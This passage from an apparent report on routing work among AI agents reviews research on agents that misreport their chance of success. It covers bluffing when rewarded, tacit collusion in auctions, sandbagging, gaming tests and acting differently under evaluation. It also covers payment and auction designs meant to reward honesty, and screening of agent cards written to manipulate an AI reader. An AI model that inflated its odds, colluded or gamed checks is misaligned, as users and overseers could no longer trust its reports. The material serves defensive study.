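Ma and colleagues also tested an automated repair. One agent read the record of a failed run and identified the fault, a second changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. In the contract workflow, the agents added a check that allowed signing only with evidence of a legal review. Opening the policy tool didn't count as a review. The evidence had to belong to that contract and review request and cover every material topic.

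In 20 new runs with the repaired workflow, the system never signed the contract and always escalated it, which was correct because every contract in the test was defective. But a check that blocked every contract would have scored just as well, so the test doesn't show how often the repaired workflow would delay a sound one. The retest also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't among the ten models in the main routing experiment, so its results can't be compared with an earlier misrouting rate for the same model.

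The added check limits the damage from a bad choice of reviewer, but it doesn't by itself improve the orchestrator's choices. If the orchestrator still picks the general analyst, the company pays for a review it can't use and still needs a legal review.

### Agents that know their true odds

An agent that gives an inflated forecast may just be overconfident. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, ruled out this explanation by telling a model its true chance of success and checking whether the model reported that number.

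Their game has two rounds. In each round, a user has a task worth 1.00 and can either do it herself, which always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay an agent 0.10 to try it. If the agent's chance of success is p, delegating is worth p − 0.10 on average and doing the task herself is worth 0.50, so she should delegate only if p is above 0.60. The agent's chance is 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones. Only the agent observes whether the task is easy or hard, and it reports either 0.85 or 0.15 as its chance of success.

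The agent earns its fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails. Its reputation restrains it, because the user updates her beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability before the second round. She sees whether the agent succeeded only if she delegated the task.

Arghal and colleagues prove that consistent honesty can't be an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed every report, she would put a failure down to bad luck, so an agent could bluff on a hard task without damaging its reputation. Bluffing is riskier when a single failure would cost the agent the user's trust. Suppose the agent gives weight δ to this round's fee and 1 − δ to the next. A bluff on a hard task earns 0.10 now but has an 85% chance of failing and losing the next fee. It pays if:

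0.10 × δ > 0.85 × 0.10 × (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is above about 0.46, so an agent that cares mostly about the current fee will always bluff, while a more patient one will bluff only some of the time.

The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b in the agent's role about 4,000 times, varying δ and the user's initial beliefs. It reported a 0.85 chance of success on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of hard ones, even though it had information showing that its real chance on the hard tasks was 0.15.

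The prompt encouraged this by telling the model to maximise its payoff and describing it as a strategic agent whose report "need not match its true probability". The experiment therefore shows that the model will inflate its odds when it has permission and a financial reason, but not how often it would do so without being told it could. The bluffing rate also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With four other versions, the model bluffed on 62% to 86% of hard tasks.

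The model bluffed less than would have been profitable. Where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72% of them. One reason was that it underestimated the user's trust. When she was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. A model that estimated her trust more accurately might bluff more.

The game modeled the user with a formula that updated beliefs perfectly. An orchestrator built on a language model may be easier to mislead. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), customers run by language models repeatedly bought services from better-informed experts, also run by language models. The customers seemed to respond mostly to prices, which let the experts get away with widespread fraud.

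### What a bluffed report is still worth

A report of 0.85 becomes much less informative once agents bluff, especially if the agent is weak. In the game, a strong agent gets easy tasks 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. Suppose both report 0.85 on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. For the weak agent, the share of its high reports that come from easy tasks is:

(0.20 × 0.98) / (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.56) ≈ 0.30

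Its chance of success after a high report is then 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.15, or about 36%. The same calculation gives about 76% for the strong agent. A user who knew which agent was which should delegate to the strong one after a high report and ignore the weak one's reports.

Arghal and colleagues estimated how much users lose by taking agents' reports at face value. Across the situations they tested, the model's bluffing eliminated 68% of what the user would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often agents bluff could recover only 29% of that loss. She could not recover the rest because when an agent gives the same report for easy and hard tasks, she cannot use it to distinguish them.

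The researchers then gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions without telling it its odds. It answered each question twice, once when simply asked for its confidence and once as a move in the game. This produced 1,088 pairs of answers, covering 478 different questions.

| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
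| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct answers when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but more of the increase came from lower accuracy than from higher stated confidence. The researchers couldn't establish why accuracy fell. Stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is probably the bigger problem for an orchestrator because rescaling can't fix it. In the game, 56% of the confidence reports were exactly 100%.

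*The Confidence Game* has only one agent, and the user's alternative is to do the task herself. It doesn't measure what happens when A, B and C compete for the same contract. Competition could encourage larger claims, since an honest agent may lose the job to one that bluffs, but it also gives the user another agent to try after a failure.

### Deliberate understatement

An agent could also avoid work by understating its ability. This would be harmful if it happened often, but there is very little evidence on it.

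In *The Confidence Game*, an agent can have a different reason to understate its chances. The user learns nothing about an agent she doesn't hire, so an agent can protect its reputation by giving a low report and avoiding a task it might fail. In theory, agents will report easy tasks as hard only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest, and in that case they will also report some hard tasks as easy. In the experiment, gpt-oss-120b gave a low report on only 33 of about 2,000 easy tasks. Its own payoff estimates favoured the low report in 32 of the 33, so most of these understatements look deliberate. However, 21 of the 33 were mistakes given how the user actually behaved.

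In these cases, the agent earns a fee for every task the user delegates and pays nothing to carry it out. It has no work to avoid, so the cases aren't evidence that agents avoid work. The cautious legal reviewer in *EAIR* isn't good evidence either, since its prompt pushed it to mention a backlog and a long delay.

Related research on sandbagging mostly concerns a different motive. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as deliberately suppressing ability in evaluations. Models can do this when instructed, but that doesn't mean they would avoid a routine task by hiding an ability.

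*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a case closer to ordinary use, in which a model performed normally on most subjects but said it was unable to help on sensitive topics concerning its own provider. The case study covers only one model, and the pattern may reflect a policy about those topics rather than reluctance to work.

None of these studies gave an agent a reason to avoid work and then checked whether it understated its ability. A test could give an agent the same reward whether or not it takes a job, tell it its true odds of success, and see whether the odds it reports fall as the work gets longer. An agent inside a company may be in a similar position if nobody rewards it for taking on more tasks.

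In the running example, if A understated its success rate, the routing would change once the orchestrator stopped believing B's claim. Suppose the orchestrator has corrected B's rate to 0.55, and A claims 0.60 to avoid the forty-page contract. The orchestrator then picks C and succeeds 72% of the time in the long run, instead of 88% with A.

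## Rewarding accurate reports: scoring rules, auctions and penalties

Agent B's publisher can write 0.95 on a card as easily as 0.55. Mittal argues that claims this easy to make cause an agent network to resemble the used-car market in the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and leave the market, which lowers the average quality and drives out the next-best cars.

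The same could happen to agents A, B and C. Suppose a correct review is worth 1.00 to the client, and producing a review costs A 0.75, C 0.65 and B 0.40. A client who knew the true success rates would pay up to 0.88 for A, 0.72 for C and 0.55 for B, so all three could make a profit. A client who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, about 0.72, which is less than A's cost of 0.75, so A leaves. The client will then pay at most 0.635, the average for B and C. That is less than C's cost of 0.65, so C leaves too, and only B remains.

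Quality can fall even if no publisher leaves the market. Mittal proves that when claims are free and unchecked, no publisher gains by spending money on reliability, because clients treat its agent as average whether or not it does.

### When honesty pays

Mittal also derives the condition under which honest claims can survive. Let g be what an unreliable agent gains when clients mistake it for a reliable one. Suppose a reliable agent can prove its ability at a cost of h, for example by passing a test, and faking the same proof costs an unreliable agent h + c. Clients can then tell the two apart if:

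h ≤ g < h + c

The proof must be worth its cost to the reliable agent but not to the unreliable one. If it costs the reliable agent nothing, the condition is c > g, where c is the cost of sustaining a false claim and g is the gain from it. Mittal illustrated this with a simulated market in which agents succeeded either 55% or 92% of the time, so g was 0.37. As c rose past 0.37, the share of agents that overclaimed fell from a majority to almost none. The simulation uses the same assumptions as the proof, so it isn't separate evidence about real networks.

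Part of c can come from losing future work. Suppose clients catch an overclaim with probability p on each job, and the agent values each job at a fraction s of the one before it. By Mittal's rough estimate, the agent loses about:

p × g × s / (1 − s)

This is more than g when p is above (1 − s)/s. For an agent with s = 0.9, the chance of detection per job would need to be above about 11%. With s = 0.5, even certain detection would only balance the gain. The threat also fails if a publisher can drop an agent that has been caught and register it again under a new name.

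### Paying by a quadratic score

An orchestrator can make inaccurate reports costly by tying part of an agent's pay to how accurate its forecast turns out to be. One option is the formula that Hathidara used as a training reward, where r is now the reported chance of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

payment = 1 − (r − y)²

As with the training reward, the average payment is highest when the agent reports its true chance of success, p. Any other report r lowers the average by (r − p)². If the payment were instead 1 minus the unsquared distance between r and y, the average would rise steadily with r for any p above 0.5, and B would do best by claiming to be certain of success.

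Under the quadratic rule, B earns 0.7525 on average by reporting 0.55 and 0.5925 by reporting 0.95, which is (0.95 − 0.55)² = 0.16 less. But the inflated claim may also win B the job, and if the job is worth more than 0.16 on the same scale, B still gains by inflating. If A reports its true 0.88, B only needs to claim slightly more than that, which reduces its average earnings by only about 0.11.

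Agent C is harder to deter than B because it starts closer to A. Raising its report from 0.72 to just above 0.88 lowers its expected payment by about 0.026. If winning is worth 1.00, the orchestrator would have to multiply all payments by about 9 to deter B and by 39 to deter C. For an agent one percentage point behind A, the factor would be 10,000. The factor rises this quickly because the penalty is proportional to the square of the exaggeration, while the value of winning stays the same.

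### Offsetting the gain from winning

The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, or APSM, removes the prize. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, designed it for platforms that choose among agents by their stated confidence. It combines four payments:

- The platform subtracts whatever the agent gains from being chosen.
- It charges the agent for the value that the other agents would have provided in its place, according to their reports.
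- It pays the agent for the value of its work if the result is correct.
- It pays the quadratic score on the agent's report.

The last two payments require someone to check the result. The platform checks a random sample of results and divides these payments by the probability of a check, so their average is the same as if it checked every result.

The table applies these rules to agent B when A reports 0.88, C reports 0.72 and a correct review is worth 1.00.

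| Average payment to B | B reports 0.55 and A wins | B reports 0.95 and B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being chosen, after subtraction | 0 | 0 |
| Charge for displacing A | 0 | −0.88 |
| Payment for correct work | 0 | 0.55 |
| Quadratic score | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.26 |

B now loses 0.49 by making the false claim, instead of 0.16, and winning no longer makes up for it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler rule, which Boutilier proposed in 2011, also makes truth the best report. It subtracts the gain from being chosen and pays the quadratic score, without the other two payments. Under that rule B would lose only 0.16, but winning would bring no gain to offset the loss. The extra payments in APSM are useful mainly when agents miscalculate, because they increase the loss from a mistake that changes the winner.

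Zhou and colleagues tested the rules on 200 web searches. Six agents, built on two small Qwen models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each proposed material for an answer, and the platform chose two of the six. The researchers recorded each agent's confidence before telling it what was at stake. When agents learned that they would benefit from being chosen, they raised their stated confidence by 22 percentage points compared with agents the researchers simply asked again. 96% of the agents whose original confidence was too low to be chosen now reported enough to pass the cut-off. Adding a quadratic score reduced the increase to seven points, but 52% of them still passed.

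In a second test, the agents could use a calculator that listed the average payoff of every permitted report but didn't mark the best one. The agents still chose what to report.

| Payment rule | Average distance from original confidence | Agents that crossed the cut-off | Choices that matched the original confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Boutilier's rule | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
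| APSM | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both rules that remove the prize worked very well, and the simpler one reproduced the honest choice more often. APSM did better in simulations where a program picked the reports and the researchers added errors to its payoff calculations. APSM changed the outcome in 11.2% of cases, compared with 18.6% for Boutilier's rule.

The calculator probably accounts for much of this success. With only a quadratic score, more agents crossed the cut-off when they had the calculator than when they didn't, perhaps because they could use it to find profitable exaggerations. Zhou and colleagues didn't test either of the better rules without it, so it is unknown whether a model that had only read a description of APSM would report honestly.

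APSM also requires the platform to know exactly what winning is worth to the agent. In a simulation where the platform misjudged this by 5%, only 46.5% of choices matched the honest ones, compared with about 15% under Boutilier's rule. An orchestrator would struggle to estimate this value so precisely for B, because B's publisher may also want a new client or a good reference.

### The cost of audits

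APSM assumes that every agent has finished its work before it reports its confidence. In contract review, the orchestrator needs the reports first to avoid paying for three reviews. It could collect the reports, pick a winner and then audit randomly selected agents, including losers. At the researchers' default audit rate of 30%, the two losers would produce an average of 0.6 extra reviews per contract.

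Auditing also requires someone to establish the right answer, which takes a lawyer two hours per contract. If the orchestrator decides independently whether to audit each of the three agents, with a 30% chance for each, it will audit at least one of them on 66% of contracts (1 − 0.7³). That averages 1.3 hours of a lawyer's time per contract. Auditing all three agents on the same random 30% of contracts would reduce the average to 0.6 hours, because one set of answers can be used to check all three, and each agent would still face the same chance of an audit.

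Fewer audits make payments more erratic. At an audit rate of 10%, the platform multiplies each audited payment by ten. Zhou and colleagues found that the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing on the web searches and 30 times as high on a database task. In more than half of the rounds, no agent was audited. The proof that honesty pays assumes that agents care only about their average earnings, but a small publisher with bills to pay may also care a great deal about how much its earnings vary.

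### Second-price auctions for tasks

Auctions are another way to make honesty profitable. In a second-price auction for a task, each agent bids a price for doing it, the lowest bidder wins, and the orchestrator pays the winner the second-lowest bid. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so it can't do better than bid its true cost. If it bids higher, it may lose a job that would have paid more than the work costs, and if it bids lower, it may win one that pays less.

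This works for costs, but the orchestrator also cares about success. Suppose a correct review is worth $400 to the company.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review | $60 | $20 | $40 |
| True success rate | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Average value of a review minus its cost | $292 | $200 | $248 |

An auction on cost alone picks B and pays it $40, although A would be worth $92 more to the company and the agents together. The orchestrator could also ask for success rates and rank the agents by the last row. But B can then report a success rate of 0.95, which raises its figure to $360. If the orchestrator follows the second-price logic and pays B in advance, it pays $88, the most it can offer while keeping the $292 that A seemed to provide. B then makes a $68 profit whether or not its review is right.

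Researchers in mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good outcome, call this problem execution uncertainty. In an example from *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014), a film company needs a contractor to render images, and only the contractors know their own costs and chances of success. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2013) changes the order of events so that agents report, the centre assigns the tasks, and it pays the agents only after they have attempted them.

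In the contract example, the winner could receive $400 for a correct review and nothing for a wrong one, and pay a fixed charge equal to the runner-up's figure in the table. Agent A would pay $248 and earn $44 on average:

0.88 × $400 − $248 − $60 = $44

If B won by claiming 0.95, it would have to pay A's figure of $292 and would lose $92 on average:

0.55 × $400 − $292 − $20 = −$92

B's claim still determines whether it wins the auction, but what it then earns depends on its actual success, so B does better by telling the truth and losing.

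The drawback is that an honest agent can still lose money on a contract. A makes $92 when its review is right but loses $308 when it is wrong, which happens on 12% of contracts. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* requires only that honest agents don't lose money on average. A publisher may refuse such terms or be unable to pay. The company also has to find out whether each review was right, or audit a sample and scale up the payments as in APSM.

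*Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2015) proves that payment after verified results leads to the best assignment if and only if values are multilinear, meaning that value changes linearly with each agent's chance of success when the others' chances stay the same. A $400 review meets this condition because each extra percentage point is worth $4, but the condition fails if a client would pay much more to go from 98% to 99% than from 55% to 56%. A similar condition applies when the chance of success is calculated by combining several agents' opinions of one another.

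Two recent designs adapt auctions to language models. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) uses both providers' estimates of their own capability and a separate evaluator. Its guarantee of truthful reporting holds only under its assumptions about the errors that providers and the evaluator make. *IEMAS* (2026) combines an auction meant to promote truthful reports with a method for reusing earlier computation.

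### Collusion

Second-price payments depend on the runner-up, which gives agents a reason to collude against the orchestrator. If C stays out of the auction, B becomes the runner-up and A pays $200 instead of $248. A gains $48, and C loses nothing because it wasn't going to win, so A could pay C to stay out. A publisher that owned both agents could keep C out without such an agreement.

APSM is also vulnerable to collusion, which Zhou and colleagues' proof does not cover. If C lowers its report from 0.72 to 0.55, A's charge falls by 0.17, while C's quadratic score falls by only about 0.03. Language models may collude without being told to. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models tacitly colluded when they met repeatedly in an auction. An orchestrator could look for agents whose reports drop when a particular rival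 is bidding, but it would need many auctions to tell this pattern from chance.

### Agora and SALE

Some systems use auctions to choose a model without paying anyone. In *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), a planner splits a question into steps and asks each candidate model how confident it is about each step. The system corrects these figures using results on earlier tasks, then calculates:

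bid = (corrected confidence)^γ − β × cost

The exponent γ is at most 1 and makes small differences between high confidences matter less. The weight β sets how much cost matters. The highest bid wins the step. The winner receives no money, so the design gives models no reason to exaggerate or to be honest, and it relies instead on correcting their mistakes.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
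|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (scientific papers and figures) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

When the auction used the models' raw confidence, it did worse than the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, because overconfident models won steps they couldn't do. Correcting the confidence made the auction better on all five, although the gain on SciCode was tiny and each AIME problem shifts the score by 3.3 points. Splitting the questions into steps also helped, accounting for half of the 3.8-point gain on MMLU-Pro.

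Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, replace the number with a short plan. In their system, SALE, four Qwen3 models of different sizes each write a plan, and all four rate every plan, including their own, from 0 to 5. SALE combines these ratings with a measure of how varied the plan's wording is, then subtracts an estimated cost based on the model's price and the plan's length. A model cheaper than the provisional winner can use plans from similar past auctions to submit a better one.

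On search and coding tasks, SALE gave the largest model 52% less work and cut costs by 35%. It also solved slightly more tasks than the largest model alone, 67.3% against 63.8% in search and 61.1% against 58.4% in coding. Writing and judging the plans made up less than 1% of the total computing cost, because carrying out a task can use millions of tokens.

A plan gives the orchestrator more to examine than a single number like 0.95. For the forty-page contract, B's plan might show that B would read each page separately and so miss conflicts between distant clauses. But a publisher competing for paid work could train its agent to write plans that judges like, and neither SALE nor the other system has been tested with bidders that profit from winning.

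### Whether language models bid truthfully

A model may not report honestly even when honesty is its best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two Llama models in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder's best bid was therefore its own value for the item, which the prompt stated. The bidder with the highest value, 90, bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials when it ran on Llama 4 Scout. When it ran on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it did so in only one of 30 trials, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

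The right bidder won every time with both models because the next-highest value was well below 75, so an operator who checked only the winners would not have noticed the difference between the models. Llama 4 Scout could have copied the number from its prompt, so the perfect record doesn't show that it understood the incentives. An agent asked for its chance of reviewing a contract correctly would not have the answer in its prompt.

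How the auction presents the choice also affects the bids. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave four older models values of up to $49. The models bid too little on average, by $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. Many of their written plans described bidding below value to keep a profit, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bid. Gemma's average error fell to $0.30 in another version, where the price rose step by step and the model only had to say whether it would stay in.

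Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, but not what they pay, also reduced the average size of their errors, from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about their opponents made the errors larger. More capable models were already close to truthful, so none of these changes could help them much. An orchestrator assigning tasks could keep lowering the price it offers and let each agent drop out when the price no longer covers its costs.

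### Reputation penalties

Scores and auctions need verified results, but a platform may have only complaints. Yang and colleagues simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings and competed for sales. Instructions to be honest did little, with fabrication rates between 63% and 80% under competitive pressure. The researchers then lowered each seller's reputation, and with it the seller's sales, according to this formula:

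penalty = strength × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate above 7.5%)

The 7.5% allowance protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule but only 91% under a constant penalty. The penalty grows with reputation because the simulation assumes that misled buyers are less likely to complain about a seller they trust.

The penalty reduced the harm to buyers by moving sales away from dishonest sellers, but by itself it hardly changed what those sellers wrote. Fabrication fell only when the researchers also gave a seller a short note each time its reputation dropped, telling it to reconsider whatever might have caused the drop. When this note, which didn't mention honesty, stayed in the seller's memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones. A generic note given at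 the same moments had almost no effect. Explaining the penalty in the prompt led the models to talk about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false.

Complaints would be a weaker signal in contract review, where a client may discover a missed clause years later or never. Yang and colleagues found that their penalty fails when misled buyers are hardly more likely to complain than satisfied ones, because a dishonest seller can then keep complaints within the allowance.

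### The objection that models don't respond to incentives

All these payments assume that whoever makes the report wants to be paid. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that a language model lacks the fixed preferences a payment rule needs, since the same model can rank the same outcomes differently under two prompts. It proves that for any payment scheme in the standard family of truthful auctions, some set of prompts makes lying the better strategy. The proof does not show how often such prompts occur in practice.

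The experiments suggest that models respond to incentives, but unreliably. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' unaided test exaggerated when winning was rewarded, and exaggerated less when a quadratic score penalized it. Yang and colleagues' sellers mostly ignored a penalty until something drew their attention to it. An orchestrator therefore can't assume that a rule proven to reward honesty will produce honest reports from a particular model, and should compare the reports with results before relying on them.

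The objection is weaker for agents from outside publishers. A publisher chooses the model, writes the prompt and receives the money, so it has an interest in being paid however the prompt is worded. If B loses $92 per contract on average, its publisher has a reason to lower the claim on the card or correct B's forecasts, even if the model has no information about the payment rule. This also applies when 0.95 is B's actual estimate rather than a deliberate exaggeration, provided that the publisher checks the accounts. A company that runs all its own agents doesn't get this incentive from payments between them, because the money stays within the company.

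## Checking a claim before relying on it

An orchestrator can check a claim before acting on it, so it doesn't have to wait for payments to make publishers honest. A program can confirm in a fraction of a second that a card has the right fields, while a proper test of contract review can take a lawyer a week. It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, since an agent that fails one needs no further checking.

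| Check | Main cost | Result for agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the card well formed? | A fraction of a second | Passes |
| Who published it? | A fraction of a second | The card has no signature |
| Does the text try to sway the reader? | A few seconds of a language model's time | Unclear |
| Does the agent pass tasks with known answers? | 20 reviews and 40 hours of a lawyer's time | Fails |
| Has a trusted party tested it? | As much work or more, which many clients can share | Nobody has |

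Only the last two checks look at the agent's work. The others look at its card.

### Form and origin

SECCARD, a system that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built to validate agent cards, first checks that a file has all eight fields that A2A requires. This removes error pages and unrelated files that a web server returned by mistake. Developers can check their own cards with the A2A Inspector, a web tool that, according to Ghumare, shows an agent's raw messages next to a validation report. Agent B's card passes this kind of check, but so would a card for an agent that doesn't exist.

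The orchestrator can then check where the card came from. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing a card optional, and only recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card.

To verify a signature, the client fetches the public key and checks the signature against the card's text. A valid signature proves that the holder of the matching private key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true.

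A signature may not show who the publisher is, because the signature block can supply the address of the key. Someone could copy agent A's card, change the web address where work is sent, and sign the copy with their own key, and the copy would pass the test. The client is protected only if it knows from another source, such as its own list of trusted keys, which key belongs to A's publisher. Ghumare therefore separates verification from trust. After verifying the signature, the client still has to decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

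A registry can help by tying keys to known publishers. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry that first confirms that the applicant controls its domain. The registry then issues certificates that link the agent's identity to its key and version, and records the registration in a log that exposes later tampering. The prototype took 58 milliseconds on average to register an agent and handled more than 19,000 registrations per second. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a verified identity doesn't guarantee correct output, good service or harmless behaviour.

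Checking identity is still worthwhile, because a test result is useful later only if the orchestrator can recognise the same agent again.

### Text that tries to sway the reader

The reader of an agent card is often a language model, so the text can influence its choice of agent as well as inform it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten kinds of misleading card. Some are written to get the agent selected, using instructions to the reader, unsupported boasts or appeals to the program that screens the cards. Others misdescribe the agent, for example by exaggerating its skills or listing skills that look harmless separately but are risky in combination. Still others are written to get past inspection by disguising or burying text, or by leaving information out.

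To find out how common such cards are, two annotators independently read the 310 valid cards from the researchers' probe of 36.1 million domains. They agreed on 300 and discussed the other ten, all borderline between benign and suspicious. In the end they judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. Clear manipulation was rare, although a single case gives only a rough idea of the true rate. The annotators judged the text alone, so a benign label is not evidence that an agent does what its card claims.

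The researchers then asked nine language models to pick out the 28 suspicious or malicious cards. The models had no tools or memory, so a card that manipulated one could not make it take further action.

| Judge | Caught (of 28) | False alarms (of 282) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 |
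| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every problem card, but at its false-alarm rate an orchestrator with 15 honest candidates would turn away about seven of them. False alarms matter a lot because benign cards outnumber the others ten to one. GPT-5.5 agreed best with the annotators, yet 14 of the 39 cards it flagged were benign. A flag from such a judge is better used to prompt a human review of the card than to reject the agent automatically.

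The choice of test cards also mattered. When the researchers added misleading content to 60 benign cards, in ten versions each, GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On 260 wholly artificial cards, it caught 92%, while Mistral Nemo caught only 26%, though it had caught 27 of the 28 real ones. Stricter scoring of the artificial cards doesn't explain the gap. A judge had to call a malicious card malicious, not just suspicious, but Mistral Nemo also missed 73% of the artificial cards that were only suspicious. An operator should therefore test a judge on cards like the ones it will screen.

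Security scanners for agent skills (written instructions that an agent can load) are similarly inconsistent. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills in the public registry of the OpenClaw agent. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%). Unless the scanners were looking for different things, at least one was wrong in each of those cases.

In the running example, a judge might flag B's card, because Guirao Aguilera and colleagues count unsupported performance figures as a possible sign of manipulation. But the judge might also flag "90% accuracy" on A's card for the same reason, even though A's figure is nearly right. To tell the two claims apart, the orchestrator has to look at the agents' work.

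### Tests with known answers

Mittal suggests that before entrusting an agent with a real contract, a caller should send it a challenge, which is a task whose answer the caller already knows. For contract review, the caller needs contracts in which a lawyer has already found every conflict with the policy.

Suppose A, B and C each review the same 20 long contracts, and their results come out close to their true success rates. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each agent, using Wilson's formula:

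interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of contracts the agent got right, n is the number of contracts and z is 1.96.

| Agent | Claimed success rate | Correct reviews | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 18 of 20 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| B | 0.95 | 11 of 20 | 0.34 to 0.74 |
| C | 0.70 | 14 of 20 | 0.48 to 0.85 |

The test rules out B's claim, because an agent that really succeeded 95% of the time would get 11 or fewer right only about once in five million such tests.

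The orchestrator could usually reject the claim with less work by deciding in advance to stop at the fourth wrong review. An agent with a true rate of 0.95 would make at least four mistakes in 20 contracts less than 2% of the time. B would make its fourth mistake after about nine contracts on average, and would finish all 20 with fewer than four only about 0.5% of the time.

It is much harder to tell A from C, whose intervals overlap. A standard formula gives the number of contracts that each agent would need to review:

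n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.88 and p₂ = 0.72, n is about 94, which gives the test an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Telling A from B takes only about 25 contracts each because their success rates are far apart. Telling an agent at 0.88 from one at 0.86 would take about 4,400 each.

At two hours per contract, preparing the answers for 94 contracts would take a lawyer 188 hours. A and C can review the same contracts, so the lawyer has to do this only once. Fewer contracts would be enough if the two agents tended to fail on the same ones.

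However, the orchestrator can make a good choice without being certain which agent is better. If it picks whichever of A and C scored higher on 20 contracts, and chooses at random when they tie, it will wrongly pick C about 10% of the time. That mistake lowers the success rate by 16 percentage points, so the average loss is only 1.6 points. Testing another 74 contracts would reduce that loss but take 148 hours of a lawyer's time. The extra testing may be worthwhile for a company with thousands of contracts to review, but probably not for one with fifty.

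### Leaked answers and special treatment

These calculations assume that the agent hasn't seen the test before. If the contracts and answers are public, B's publisher could train the agent on them, deliberately or by accident. If B had memorised the answers to half of the test, its expected score would be:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775

That would put B ahead of C, whose true rate is 0.72.

New test tasks avoid this problem. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes that an agent write a fresh challenge whenever it meets another agent and judge the reply itself, without a central authority. Its challenges test only basic language skills that any capable agent has, so B would presumably pass. But the orchestrator could apply the same idea to contract review by adding conflicting clauses to a contract that a lawyer has already approved. It would then know the right answer without a new legal review. However,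 inserted clauses may be easier to spot than the conflicts in real contracts.

An agent may also do well on a test without being good at the task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that an agent can optimise a stand-in for the real goal, change the object under evaluation, or select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful. For example, if a test counted only missed conflicts, an agent could get a perfect score by flagging every clause in the contract, so the test also has to count the harmless clauses flagged.

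An agent may also behave differently when it is tested. The models that Tomašev and colleagues mention sometimes did worse on purpose when they detected an evaluation, but a publisher that wants work has an incentive to do better on tests. It could run a stronger model whenever a request looks like a test, and a cheaper one for ordinary customers. The orchestrator can make this harder by sending test contracts from the same account and in the same format as real ones. But if one contract in ten is a test, the orchestrator has to give B 180 real jobs while it collects 20 test results.

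### Attestation

Few clients would pay for 188 hours of a lawyer's time to compare two agents. If fifty clients shared the test, each would pay for less than four hours. Attestation lets clients share a test, because the agent can show any of them the same signed result from an independent tester.

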